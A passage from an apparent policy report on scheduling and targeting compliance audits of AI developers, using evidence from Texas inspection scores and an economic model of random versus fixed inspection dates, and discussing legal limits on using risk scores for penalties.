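| By the plant's own score | −55.3% | −9.6% | −45.7% |
| By the firm's score | −76.2% | −8.7% | −67.5% |

Most of the benefit came from deterrence. An owner who knows that a violation at one plant will bring inspectors to all the others has more reason to prevent it. This deterrence works only if owners expect the regulator to follow through, but Leisten and Vreugdenhil argue that better targeting could help even without such a commitment. When single-plant firms were included, the firm's score had a much smaller advantage, at 48.0% against 41.7%.

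An AI regulator could link a developer's models or obligations in the same way, for example by checking safety testing when incident reports are late. But the typical firm in Texas had a simple structure, often with one person responsible for compliance, and the plants included petrol stations and dry cleaners. At a large AI company, separate teams may handle incident reports and safety tests. A failure by one team would then be weaker evidence about the other, and the threat of wider scrutiny might not reach the people who could prevent the failure.

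### Fixed or random dates?

Earlier examples showed why a predictable audit encourages preparation. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that the best timing also depends on what the regulator wants from the audit. In the model, a firm's quality switches between high and low at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm profits from its reputation, the public's estimate of its quality, and each inspection reveals its true quality.

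If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. Everyone knows the firm's quality just after an inspection, so another would add almost nothing until uncertainty has grown.

If the regulator mainly wants to encourage effort, inspections should be random and equally likely at every moment. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has the least reason to make an effort right after an inspection. The intervals must be short enough to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary as the next date approaches. Random inspection keeps the incentive constant and so needs fewer inspections.

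The model gives the size of the difference. Let *r* be the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, λ the rate at which quality is redrawn, and *k* the cost of effort relative to the benefit of a good reputation. Define *q* = *k*(*r* + λ)/λ. Full effort then requires

random inspections at a rate of at least (*r* + λ)*q*/(1 − *q*), or

fixed inspections at most ln(1/*q*)/(*r* + λ) apart.

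With *r* = 0.1 and λ = 1 per year, and *k* = 0.2, *q* is 0.22. Random inspections are then needed only once every 3.2 years on average, while fixed inspections must be at most 1.4 years apart.

When both aims matter, the best policy may combine fixed and random inspection dates. After each inspection, the firm has a "holiday" with no inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times. With the numbers above and a one-year holiday, it would inspect 57% of firms immediately and the others at a rate of 0.31 a year. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates become more attractive when inspections are cheap, and random ones when the firm's effort is expensive.

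The theory leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes that inspections make no errors, that reputation is the only incentive, and that the regulator can commit to its plan. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would strengthen the case for fixed inspection dates. They also note that complaints and accidents can justify an inspection.

### A schedule for AI developers

These results support a mix of annual audits, checks after releases and a small reserve of random checks. The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 suits duties that leave dated records. It also ensures that no developer goes unchecked just because its proxies show no signs of a problem.

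Releases justify extra checks. If a release in the month after the clean audit doubles the developer's chance of falling out of compliance that month, the probability of violation passes 12.5% in the second month instead of the fourth. But the developer chooses its release date, so it can prepare for a check that always follows immediately. For conditions that the developer could improve temporarily, such as access to model weights, the auditor could check on a random day in the three months after the release.

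The random reserve both deters violations and helps measure compliance, but a very small one deters little. With six developers and two surprise checks a year, each developer has a 2.8% chance of being checked in any month. In the earlier inspection game, where a month of violation was worth $1 million, this would deter a developer only if an adverse finding cost it at least $45 million. A 12.5% monthly chance was enough when the loss was $10 million, but reaching that would take nine checks a year. The auditor would also learn little about compliance from two visits unless it examined a random sample of training runs on each.

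### Why a score can justify a check but not a penalty

At the 12.5% threshold, seven out of eight developers that receive a check are compliant. That is acceptable if the check is fairly cheap and the auditor keeps the selection confidential, but the same threshold would be indefensible for a fine. Even after the alarm and the adverse audit in the running example, the probability of violation was 93.2%, so if every developer in that position were fined, about one in 15 of those fined would be compliant.

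American law already allows inspections on weaker grounds than it requires for penalties. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses them entry. They can obtain one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan, even without evidence of a violation there. Courts would have to decide whether a statistical model of AI developers counts as such a plan.

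Texas uses its scores in penalties only after inspectors have established a violation, when the firm's score can raise or lower the fine by 10%. The rules for calculating scores are public. Old violations count for less each year and stop counting after five. The state also adjusts scores for the complexity of a plant, so that a large site does not score worse simply because more rules apply to it. An AI regulator would need a similar adjustment for developers with many models.

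Publishing even a fair score can punish a developer. Blundell and colleagues describe a public watch list of polluters that had failed to fix their violations promptly, which appears to have raised plants' costs by drawing attention from local politicians and environmental groups. The regulator had recorded violations at those plants, but a list based on predicted violations could do the same harm to companies that had committed none.

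Selection rules can also unintentionally burden some companies more than others. In the tax study, one method favoured returns whose outcomes were hard for the model to predict. It selected more high-income taxpayers than the method that chose the largest predicted amounts, but collected no more tax. A similar rule could repeatedly select a new AI developer because its short record makes its compliance hard to predict. The auditor should therefore compare how often each kind of developer is checked with how often those checks find a problem.

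Developers also need a way to correct the facts behind a score, such as by showing that an alarm came from a false story or that a recorded breach concerned another company. Appeals should come after a surprise check but before any penalty, because an earlier appeal would give a violator time to prepare. A correction will not always change the decision to audit. If the developer in the running example had proved that the alarm in month 12 was worthless, its probability of violation would have fallen from 49.8% to 19.9%, still high enough to justify a check.
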